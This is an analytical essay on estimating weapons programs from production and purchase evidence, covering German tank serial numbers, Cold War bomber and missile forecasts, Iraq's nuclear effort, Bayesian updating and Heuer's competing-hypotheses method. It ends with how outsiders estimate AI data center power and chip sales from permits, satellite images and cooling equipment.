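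The public record does not show how often estimates based on production or purchases were wrong. Calculating an overall error rate would require a list of every such estimate and its outcome, which the released documents do not provide. CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* recounts that the agency promised in 1992 to review its old estimates on the Soviet Union for release. By 1993 it had released several hundred, mostly on subjects other than strategic weapons, and in November 1994 it added 80 on strategic forces, with some passages cut. When the estimates were written, outsiders could not track their accuracy at all. The cover note on the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) forbids readers to tell unauthorized persons that the estimate exists.

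Evidence from factories and purchases has also led to accurate estimates and to ones that were too low. These cases don't show how often such evidence misleads, because people remember them, like the overestimates, for being striking. Comparing the cases can still show what the accurate estimates had that the others lacked.

### Counting tanks by their serial numbers

In the first years of the Second World War, the Allies had poor figures for German arms production. Analysts projected prewar output forward, or estimated how much equipment the known German divisions would need. Spies and prisoners supplied many contradictory reports. According to *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947), an analyst could find a report to support any output he liked for any factory, so he chose a number that seemed reasonable.

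In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London tried another method, estimating German production from serial numbers. German manufacturers stamped these numbers on almost everything they made, to trace faults and keep track of spare parts, and the Allies had captured a lot of this equipment.

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures four of them at random, with the numbers 15, 32, 47 and 60. The factory has made at least 60 tanks. It has probably made more, since the army is unlikely to have captured the newest one. The gaps between the captured numbers suggest how many more. Below 60 there are 56 missing numbers in four gaps, an average of 14 in each, so a sensible guess is that another 14 tanks lie above 60, for a total of 74. The standard formula, as *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives it, produces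 the same answer:

M + M/k − 1 = 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74

Here M is the largest number seen and k is how many tanks the army has captured. M/k is the average step from one captured number to the next, and the formula subtracts one because a step of 15 skips only 14 tanks.

The formula assumes that the numbers run in one unbroken sequence from 1 and that the army is equally likely to capture any tank. But each type of German tank had its own series, and a central authority gave each manufacturer separate bands within it. A new model always began in a new block of 100, so the numbers at the end of the previous block often went unused. The analysts used the last two digits of the numbers in their sample to estimate how many the factories had skipped. If the factories had used every number, about a quarter of the sample should have fallen in each quarter of a block. For the Mark II tank, 42 percent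 fell in the first quarter and 10 percent in the last. The analysts checked their estimate against the serial numbers of the engines.

They worked from about 1,200 chassis numbers, many of them from captured log books and the records of repair depots. After the war the Allies obtained the German armaments ministry's own figures. The table shows average monthly tank production. The conventional figures are the combined American and British intelligence estimates from August 1942.

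| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | About 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | About 1,550 | 342 |

For August 1942, the estimate of tank production from serial numbers was 4 percent too low, while the conventional estimate was about four and a half times the actual number. The conventional estimate fits the rate that Ruggles and Brodie report as accepted for 1942, about 18,000 tanks a year, or 1,500 a month.

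The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the analysts turned to tanks only after working on tires in 1943 and so estimated 1942 production in hindsight, whereas the conventional estimate dates from August 1942. But the conventional figures had not improved much in the meantime. When the first serial-number report on tanks came out, the accepted total for all German tanks built so far was about 40,000, and the analysts found that the true total could not be more than 14,000. They did equally well with tires, estimating German output at 175,500 a month in early 1943. The true average for the year was 186,100, and other methods had given 900,000 or more.

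Ruggles and Brodie blame the inflated tank figures on the German victories in Poland and France, which Nazi propaganda had used to create a myth of invincibility. Where evidence was missing, Allied analysts relied on their impression of the enemy, as did the analysts who later credited the Soviet Union with 700 heavy bombers.

The serial numbers did not always lower an estimate. Shortly before the Normandy landings, army intelligence heard rumors that Germany was making the Mark V tank, the Panther, in large numbers. The Western Allies had captured two Panthers. Each had 48 rubber-tired wheels, and each tire carried the number of its mold. On one tank, the highest number from one of the tire makers was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about three, so the analysts concluded that this company had about 80 molds. They estimated the other makers' molds in the same way, asked British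 manufacturers how many tires a mold could produce, and allowed for replacement tires. They estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, and it actually made 276.

This estimate assumed that the factories were working at full capacity, an assumption that had misled analysts elsewhere. To test it, the analysts compared the number of molds with known production for three other types of German tank. They applied the resulting ratio to the Panther and got a similar answer. They correctly warned that Allied troops would meet more Panthers than expected.

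### Where the serial numbers misled

The analysts made their largest overestimate when they counted parts instead of finished weapons. They could not interpret the serial numbers on complete V-1 flying bombs, so they used those on components such as fuel controls. They estimated that Germany had produced 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but it had probably finished no more than 6,000. The components existed, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly. The analysts had noticed that their estimate did not fit the rate at which Germany was launching the bombs, but they could not explain the discrepancy until after the war.

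The analysts underestimated German production of assault guns, which were mounted on tank chassis, by 71 percent in 1942 and 62 percent in 1943. Their arithmetic was sound, but field teams had neglected to record the markings on these vehicles, and the sample contained no examples of many types. One collector was known for favoring Panther tanks. A separate study of the guns themselves gave the right level of production at the time, but the analysts did not adopt it.

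The first estimate of V-2 rockets was also much too low, at 670 when the actual number was 1,900. The analysts' count missed many early experimental rockets, which Germany had numbered in a separate series and used up in tests instead of firing at England or Belgium. Later estimates covered only the main series and were never wrong by more than 17 percent.

The method therefore worked when analysts counted the finished product, or something closely tied to it, and knew how their sample related to the factory's total output. When one of those conditions failed, a second source of evidence usually pointed to the mistake. The launch rate contradicted the V-1 figure, and the gun study contradicted the assault gun figure. Analysts had much less evidence from the 1955 air show in Moscow. They counted finished aircraft, but they did not know that they were seeing the same ten bombers several times.

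Cook claims in a blog post that the Americans later tried the serial-number method on Soviet bombers and that it backfired, citing a forecast of 400 Bisons and 300 Bears. But that forecast was based mainly on assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted, not on the CIA's study of Bison tail numbers.

### The Soviet missiles that American forecasts missed

The missile gap ended in September 1961, when the agencies cut their count of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to 10 to 25. For most of the following decade they made the opposite mistake. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of CIA's *Watching the Bear*, compares their long-range forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets eventually had:

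| Estimate | Launchers forecast | Date of forecast force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-63 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| NIE 11-8-64 | 400–700 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| NIE 11-8-65 | 500–1,000 | Mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| NIE 11-8-66 | 800–1,200 | Mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The errors in the last two rows might have been larger without the 1972 arms control agreement, which stopped the Soviets from starting to build new launchers. Even the Air Force, which had given the highest figures throughout the missile gap, expected only 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970.

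Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, used similar figures to attack a popular theory of the arms race. The theory was that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces, built too many weapons in response, and so provoked the Soviets into building more. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) collected 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers from the Defense Secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1971. Each prediction was a range. The actual number was higher than the middle of the range in 49 cases and higher than the top in 42. For intercontinental missiles, the middle of the range was on average two-thirds of the true figure.

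He then separated what the Americans could see from what they had to guess. A Soviet missile launcher took about a year and a half to build, and satellites photographed the construction sites. Forecasts for intercontinental missile launchers already under construction were on average only 3 percent too low, but the Soviets built about three times as many of the launchers they had not yet started as predicted. The forecasts were therefore very accurate for about 18 months ahead and far too low after that.

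Beyond that point, analysts relied on a theory of what Soviet leaders wanted. The 1965 estimate assumed that they wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", meaning enough missiles to make an American attack too costly. Wohlstetter argued that Americans had attributed their own idea about strategy to the Soviets. Analysts had overestimated the bomber force in 1956 because they thought Soviet leaders needed it to attack the United States, and they underestimated the missile force in the 1960s because they thought a few hundred missiles would be enough.

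Wohlstetter also pointed out that the missile gap concerned only intercontinental missiles. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to deploy about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe but not America. According to Garthoff, the Soviets eventually had 709. Wohlstetter reckoned that this underestimate roughly canceled out the overestimate of intercontinental missiles for 1963. As with bombers, the agencies were roughly right about the scale of the Soviet effort but overestimated how much of it was aimed at the United States.

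About five years later, a former special assistant to President Eisenhower replied to Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books. He argued that the record of the past twenty years showed "quite the reverse" and that Soviet forces had rarely turned out larger than the worst case in the estimates. His main example was the Tallinn system, a network of installations the Soviets built in the 1960s. The CIA gradually concluded that it was for shooting down aircraft, but most of the Pentagon insisted that it could stop missiles. Supporters of putting several warheads on each American missile used this supposed missile defense to justify the plan. Garthoff adds that the agencies' forecasts in the late 1960s allowed for as many as 7,000 Soviet launchers for defensive missiles; the limit in 1974 was 100.

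The two men were largely counting different things. Wohlstetter counted missiles and bombers, and his figures contradict the claim that the Soviets rarely exceeded the worst case. His critic conceded that American intelligence had "significantly underestimated" the missile build-up of the late 1960s. But Wohlstetter left out missile defenses. The dispute there was over what an installation was for, and the critic had good examples of false alarms.

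Wohlstetter's 51 predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Many are successive forecasts of the same force, so a single wrong assumption, repeated every year, could account for most of the errors. They also begin in 1962, just after the missile gap had ended. Wohlstetter himself thought that American officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate, "and sometimes even get it right".

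Wohlstetter thought that one public mistake tended to push officials towards the opposite one. Until 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth, but they expected testing to begin later than it did. After the tests and the first satellites of that year, they overcorrected, changing their nearly correct forecast for the first operational missiles to 1958 or 1959. Wohlstetter argued that embarrassment over the missile gap then encouraged the low forecasts of the 1960s.

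In 1974 Wohlstetter warned against another swing. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), an article on the Soviet build-up of the 1970s, concludes that one occurred and that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet missile force could do. By then analysts could count the missiles well, but they exaggerated performance, the last link in the inference chain. The sequence fits Wohlstetter's explanation but does not prove it, because each error also had its own causes, such as Khrushchev's boasting in 1959.

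### Iraq before 1991

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American list of targets in Iraq included two nuclear sites when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty. The federation also records an earlier belief that an Iraqi bomb program was unlikely to succeed before 1995 without substantial foreign help. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) estimated that the program had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and had cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. They thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

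To enrich uranium, Iraq relied mainly on a method that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project, its program to build the first atomic bombs. The method uses machines called calutrons, whose large magnets bend a beam of uranium particles. The lighter particles, which a bomb needs, bend more sharply. A declassified CIA paper calls the technique "antiquated" and Iraq's effort "largely indigenous". An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) argued that Iraq picked this process because countries with nuclear weapons watched the trade in advanced equipment, and because the scientific literature described it most fully.

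Foreign purchases are a biased sample of a nuclear program because they show only the parts that a country cannot make for itself. An analyst who judged Iraq's program by its purchases of advanced technology would have seen the centrifuge work, which had a lower priority, and missed most of the rest. Some purchases did point to calutrons, though. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) lists foreign-made calutron parts, and machines for winding the coils of large electromagnets, among the things that had been unknown before the war. Such machines have ordinary uses and would have meant little to an analyst who was not looking for a method from the 1940s.

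Iraq had a large program but, by its own account, had enriched far too little uranium for a bomb. Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that eight large separators were in limited operation at the main plant when the war began. Iraq said it had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 percent and 685 grams at 3 percent. Together these contained less than 70 grams of uranium-235, and a bomb takes many kilograms. Yet some observers began overestimating Iraq within months of discovering that they had underestimated it. The 1991 opinion article reported that knowledgeable people now expected Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of that year, which would have required uranium from some other source.

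The discovery also helps explain why analysts dismissed Iraq's denials about the aluminum tubes ten years later. They had good reason to trust Iraq less, but its secret work in the 1980s was a poor guide to what it could be doing after the Gulf War. Bombing and inspectors had destroyed much of the known calutron equipment, and inspectors had tagged more of it for monitoring. The tubes were also an advanced foreign purchase, the kind of sign that had revealed least about Iraq's main effort before the war.

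### The cargo of the *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993, American officials said that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran for making poison gas. China denied it. In ADST's *Spy vs Spy* (2018), a collection of oral histories, an American diplomat recalls that the Americans had a cargo manifest from customs officials in Singapore. The manifest was unusually good evidence of a purchase, since it named the goods, the ship and the container.

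The cargo could also be checked. Officials from the United States, China and Saudi Arabia inspected the ship at the Saudi port of Dammam and certified that it carried no such cargo. The diplomat remembers toys and ballpoint pens. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that China demanded a formal apology and $13 million, and that a State Department spokesman called the incident "unfortunate" without quite apologizing. The newspaper's *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* warned that China and other countries might now use the mistake to dismiss American accusations about nuclear or missile exports. A false alarm can thus make a later, correct warning harder to act on.

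The inspection established what was on the ship at Dammam, but not how the mistake had arisen. According to Stanford University News Service, a speaker named Hua said that the Chinese had taken the chemicals off before the ship sailed and had assumed that the American agent would tell Washington. If he was right, the original report was accurate but went out of date. Some American officials preferred to think that the crew had thrown the chemicals overboard or moved them to another ship at night, according to an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1993). Finding nothing on board could not change their minds, because their explanation also implied that the chemicals would be gone.

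## How far should a production or purchase sign move an analyst's judgment?

Some officials still believed in the *Yinhe*'s chemicals after inspectors had found none on board. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a standard for how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 20 percent chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is:

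new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds reflect the base rate and whatever else the analyst already knows. A likelihood ratio above one raises the odds, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

### One order, two conclusions

This example uses invented numbers. A country has either a secret centrifuge program or an ordinary rocket program, but not both. Two analysts each put the chance of a centrifuge program at 20 percent. Then they learn that the country has ordered a large batch of strong aluminum tubes. They agree that a country building centrifuges would have a 5 percent chance of placing exactly this order. They disagree only about the chance that a country building rockets would place it.

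| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Old odds of a centrifuge program | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of this order from a centrifuge program | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of this order from a rocket program | 50% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/10 | 5 |
| New odds | 0.025 | 1.25 |
| New chance of a centrifuge program | About 2% | About 56% |

Both analysts accept that the tubes could go into a centrifuge, but that only means the 5 percent is not zero. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the alternative explanation. The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons, in *Case Study*, found the same pattern in the real dispute. It considered whether the tubes suited centrifuges a fairly close question, but concluded that most agencies had been completely wrong about whether they suited rockets.

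Iraq's situation was more complicated than the example because it certainly had a rocket program and might also have had a centrifuge program. Its rocket factory would have wanted the tubes whether or not Iraq had a centrifuge program, so the likelihood ratio was close to one, and the order should have barely changed the estimated chance of such a program. The Department of Energy (DOE) could therefore say that the tubes were for rockets and still believe Iraq had a nuclear program without contradicting itself, although DOE's other evidence for one was weak.

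The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. With a ratio of five, an analyst who starts at 2 percent ends at about 9 percent, and one who starts at 50 percent ends at about 83 percent. The commission thought it reasonable for the agencies to suspect Iraq at first, given its record of hiding weapons. But it found that the suspicion had become a presumption, so that some analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. An analyst should count such a suspicion once, in the starting odds, and not again when she judges whether the tubes look wrong for a rocket.

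### Several signs from one assumption

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent signs. Three such signs, each three times as likely if a centrifuge program exists as if it doesn't, have a combined ratio of 27, which raises a 20 percent chance of a program to 87 percent. Signs are independent here if, once she knows whether the program exists, seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing the others. If all three come from one source or one assumption, they count as a single sign, and the chance rises only to 43 percent.

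The agencies made this mistake with Iraq's supposed biological weapons. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile factories for germ weapons. Largely because of him, the agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating with high confidence that it had them. He had made the factories up. A hundred reports from a man who may be lying are little stronger as evidence than one, because if he invented the first he probably invented the rest. The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where repeated items on one subject looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

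Dependence between signs is harder to notice when they come from different places. Iraq was also trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, and the agencies took these efforts as support for their view of the tubes. But a country rebuilding its missiles and rockets might buy all of these things, so they were not separate evidence of a centrifuge program. An analyst can test for this by assuming there is no such program and asking whether one ordinary explanation would account for all the signs.

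An analyst can also ask what she would have concluded without the evidence. In May 1957 the CIA and the other agencies examined whether the Soviets could be deceiving them. They admitted that they had very little evidence on Soviet missiles and relied mostly on analogy with American experience. They wrote that in most respects their estimate "would have been the same without this evidence", though they would have been less sure of it.

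At the time, they expected Soviet units to have 500 Bison and 300 Bear bombers by mid-1960. They also admitted that this forecast, like their 1956 forecast, rested more on their view of what the Soviets needed than on direct evidence. A reader who took the forecast as further evidence of a Soviet build-up would have been counting their argument about Soviet needs twice.

### When seeing nothing counts

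Missing evidence should lower an estimate when the feared program would have left visible traces and someone has looked where those traces would be. Suppose a program has a 50 percent chance of existing, and a search would have a 90 percent chance of finding it if it did. Finding nothing is then about a tenth as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't, so the chance of a program falls to 9 percent. If the search had only a 10 percent chance of success, finding nothing lowers the chance of a program only to 47 percent, and if nobody looked, it stays at 50 percent.

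The analysts who failed to confirm Soviet launch sites in 1960 had searched for them, so their failure carried some weight. In November 1990 the agencies gave too much weight to missing evidence about Iraq. Having detected no coordinated nuclear weapons program, they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. But Iraq was enriching uranium mainly by an old method that required few of the purchases they were watching for, so they could easily have missed the program.

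Iraq was harder to watch after UN inspectors left in 1998, so the lack of evidence for a nuclear program became a weaker reason to think there was none, though it was still not evidence of a program. In 1999 the agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence correctly observed that Iraq now had a better opportunity for secret work, but the committee had no specific evidence that Iraq was using that opportunity.

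### Theories that nothing can refute

An analyst who suspects deception can explain away almost any contrary evidence. The CIA dismissed Iraq's account of the tubes as a cover story, and it blamed its lack of information about Iraq's weapons partly on Iraq's skill at hiding them. The commission described the case for centrifuges as a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

Counting every possible answer as support breaks a basic rule of probability. Before an analyst asks a question, her estimate should equal the average of the estimates she would reach after each possible answer, weighted by how probable each answer is. Suppose she puts the chance that a government has a weapons program at 20 percent and is about to ask the government whether it has one. If a confession would move her to 90 percent and a denial to 40, she should already be at 40 percent or more before she asks. If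 a confession would raise her estimate, a denial has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly, because governments that have programs also deny having them.

Governments do deceive each other. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about the psychology of analysis, warned against dismissing deception because there is no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. He advised analysts to keep the possibility open at least until they had searched for it systematically and found nothing. This advice is sound if analysts first decide what a deceiver would have done differently, but otherwise they can use it to defend a bad theory indefinitely.

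The 1957 deception estimate asked what a deceiver would do. It began with facts that the Soviets could not have faked, such as the 22 Bisons and 12 Bears that competent observers had seen in the air together on 26 April 1956. It then supposed that everything else was fake, and weighed what faking it would have taken against what the Soviets would gain. It concluded that the Soviets had probably not tricked analysts into overcounting existing bombers, because the latest evidence had lowered the count and the Soviets could easily have withheld or altered much of that evidence. The analysts' forecast for 1960 proved far too high. They had too little direct evidence to test it in the same way, and the estimate acknowledged that they might be deceiving themselves.

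### Competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy is to compare rival explanations side by side. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) brought articles he had written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 to a wider audience. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. Much of the evidence may fit other answers just as well, but they never find out.

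Heuer wanted analysts to begin by listing all the reasonable explanations, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. They then draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits some explanations and not others is called diagnostic. A fever is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause fever.

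A table of this kind for Iraq's tubes, filled in with the benefit of hindsight, might look like this:

| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers could turn them into rotors | Certain | Quite likely, since both uses need strong tubes | Low |
| Iraq's buyers lied about their purpose | Likely | Likely, since sanctions banned them for either use | Low |
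| Iraq said that its tubes of this kind were for rockets | Likely, as a cover story | Likely | Low |
| The alloy and dimensions matched a rocket Iraq already made | A remarkable coincidence | Expected | High |

The analyst next drops any evidence that doesn't help her distinguish between the explanations, and ranks the explanations by how much evidence counts against each one. She checks whether her conclusion would still hold if one or two crucial pieces of evidence were wrong. Finally, she reports how likely each explanation is and lists future events that would show she was mistaken.

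Heuer included assumptions in the list of evidence because they often determine the answer. In his closing checklist, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he singles out assumptions about another country's national interest and about how it usually does things. The bomber and missile forecasts depended on both kinds.

### What happened when researchers tested the method

After the failures over Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured techniques like Heuer's, though almost nobody had tested whether they worked. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, ran one of the few randomized experiments, with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half learned Heuer's method and then used it, while the other half worked however they liked.

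The analysts had to judge how likely a captured man was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule. Analysts who used Heuer's method were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe and the others by 21, a difference that could have been due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33.

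The method helped analysts judge how useful each trait was. Their ratings tracked the traits' true value much more closely than the other group's did, but their final answers were no more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment and found a possible reason. Only 3 of the 25 analysts who used the method took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not use it. About a third of each group picked the most probable tribe.

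Heuer's table has no specific place for base rates, so an analyst can follow every step and leave them out. Its scoring rule also ignores evidence in favor of an explanation. Mandel and colleagues show that an explanation that fits four items very well but clashes strongly with a fifth would rank below one that barely fits anything but clashes only mildly with one item. Dhami and colleagues report that 19 of the 25 trained analysts did not follow this rule and instead weighed evidence for and against each explanation. The poor results may therefore partly reflect the training, which lasted only half a day, but working analysts may not get much more.

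A later experiment used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts see. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using background checks and reports from informants of varying reliability. People who used Heuer's method were no more consistent in their judgments than people who did not. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which users of the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

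Some smaller studies were slightly more favorable. In one with 24 participants, which Dhami and colleagues summarize, the method made inexperienced people less likely to read new evidence as support for their first idea, but it did not help experienced analysts.

These experiments did not test whether the method helps people think of explanations they have missed, which may be its main benefit, because the participants received a complete list. During the missile gap, analysts needed to consider that the Soviets might want hundreds of missiles but wait for a better model. They could not have learned from a table how probable that was, but making one might have prompted someone to write the possibility down.

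Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' answers far more than the method did. Many analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100 cut the average error by 35 percent, and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Not all of the gain from averaging came from the analysts' knowledge, because averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle, which shrinks the error of random guesses too. But it also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random guesses. Most of the reduction in error from averaging came from combining just two or three analysts' answers.

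### How modest errors multiply

When an analyst already knows that a program exists, she needs to estimate its size. The inference chain has five links, so it takes four conversions to get from what someone saw to what the deployed weapons can do. If each conversion is 1.5 times too high, the result is about five times too high:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1

Independent errors rarely do this much damage. If each conversion is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, all four will be too high only one time in 16. Six times in 16, two will be too high and two too low, and the errors will cancel out. The danger comes from an assumption that pushes every conversion the same way. An analyst who believes a rival is in a hurry will assume a larger factory, longer shifts, fewer rejects and faster deployment.

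By the same arithmetic, if each of the four conversions could be 1.5 times too high or too low, an analyst whose best guess is 100 weapons should give a range of about 20 to 500. The agencies' range of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 would have been narrow even if they had known which factory was making the missiles.

Modest errors cannot explain the missile gap, though. The forecast was 35 to 50 times too high, so with four conversions, each would have had to be about two and a half times too high. Most of the error came from the single assumption that the Soviets were mass-producing the missile.

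### The three errors compared

| | Bombers | Missiles | Tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign | Aircraft at an air show | Flight tests and a public boast | An order for 60,000 tubes |
| The assumption | Soviet leaders needed a large heavy bomber force | Soviet leaders wanted hundreds of missiles quickly | Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program |
| Where the chain broke | The count, then output | Output | What the object was for |
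| Size of the error | Forecast about 3.5 times too high or more | Forecast 35 to 50 times too high | No program existed |
| The most useful check | Production at the known factory | Construction of launch sites | The dimensions of Iraq's rocket |

In each case, analysts filled a gap in the evidence with a belief about what foreign leaders wanted. They gradually corrected the bomber and missile forecasts as better evidence arrived. With the tubes, analysts had plenty of evidence but misjudged how well it fitted the innocent explanation. They would probably have misread more evidence of Iraqi purchases in the same way.

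### When to act on a small chance

A government does not have to believe that a program exists before it acts. Let p be the probability that the program is real, M the cost of a missed warning and F the cost of a false alarm. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is p × M. If it acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F, assuming that the action removes the threat. Acting is the better choice when:

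p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. A government that acts whenever the chance is exactly 10 percent will respond to a false alarm nine times out of ten, and it will be right to act every time. A false alarm therefore does not prove that the decision was foolish, nor does it prove that the analysts were wrong if they put the chance at 10 percent. On Iraq, most agencies had called the evidence "compelling", which implies a much higher chance than that.

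The threshold depends on the action. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that missing a nuclear program would do 1,000 units of harm, wrongly seizing a cargo 1 unit, and wrongly invading a country 500. The threshold is then about 0.1 percent for seizing the cargo and 33 percent for invading. A 5 percent chance of a nuclear program would justify seizing the tubes but not invading. The threshold also rises if the action may fail. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent for an action certain to remove the threat, but about 18 percent for one with an even chance of removing it.

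The harm that a mistake would do should affect the official's decision but not the analyst's estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a program is 4 percent but reports 12 because a miss would be terrible. An official who acts at 10 percent will then act when he should not, because the harm of a miss is already reflected in his threshold and he has no way of knowing that the analyst counted it too. Analysts were tempted to adjust their estimates this way in 2002, when, according to the commission, they discounted the rocket explanation partly to make sure that Iraq did not fool them again.

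Roger Hilsman's 1961 missile estimate avoided this problem, although its figures were too high. He reported the largest possible force separately from the more likely one, so officials could prepare for the larger force without having to believe it was likely.

More information can also be worth seeking before acting if it could move the estimate across the threshold. The CIA passed up such information when it decided not to pursue the specifications of the Italian rocket. In the invented example, learning that the tubes matched a rocket could lower the second analyst's estimate from 56 percent to 2 percent, from above the threshold for an invasion to well below it. Finding this out would take only a request to a friendly government.

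## What can chip purchases and data centers show about AI capability?

The leading AI developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Outsiders who want to estimate a model's capability from chips and buildings need to know how many chips a site can power, how much computing those chips do, what share of that computing goes into one model, and how much capability that share produces. By late 2026 outsiders could estimate the electrical power of a large site fairly well, but they knew far less about what its chips were doing.

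Training is the long computation that gives a model its abilities. Inference means running the finished model for users. The same chips can do either, so an outsider cannot tell from the number of chips which they are being used for.

### Chip sales, permits and cooling fans

Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes estimates of the power, compute and cost of the world's largest AI data centers and tracks chip sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales says that most chipmakers do not disclose how many chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, analysts start from reported revenue and divide it among the products. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the Nvidia estimates are the most reliable, partly because the company has disclosed shipments of two generations of chips. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. Large Trainium data centers give a firm minimum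 for the number of chips, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence.

Sales figures do not show where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons.

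Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers describes a search through news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images. A modern AI data center looks different from a warehouse because it has cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often gives their number and power, and sometimes the plans for the whole site. Backup power used to be a good guide to a site's total power, but the largest new sites increasingly lack enough backup power to run at full load. Grid operators also announce large new customers.

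Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating a data center's power because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count and measure the fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products. They then allow for heat from other equipment to estimate the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing hardware. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers works out to about 212 MW.

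Most estimates are less exact. The same cooling unit can run at different settings, so its real capacity may be anywhere from half to double the estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other figures, they were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. This comparison overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted its model using some of the same figures. It thinks 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

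Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1,500 megawatts (MW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans but can still hold tens of thousands of chips. The best safeguard is several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

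The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method for this work does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder for others to check. SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a similar model, sells its results privately.

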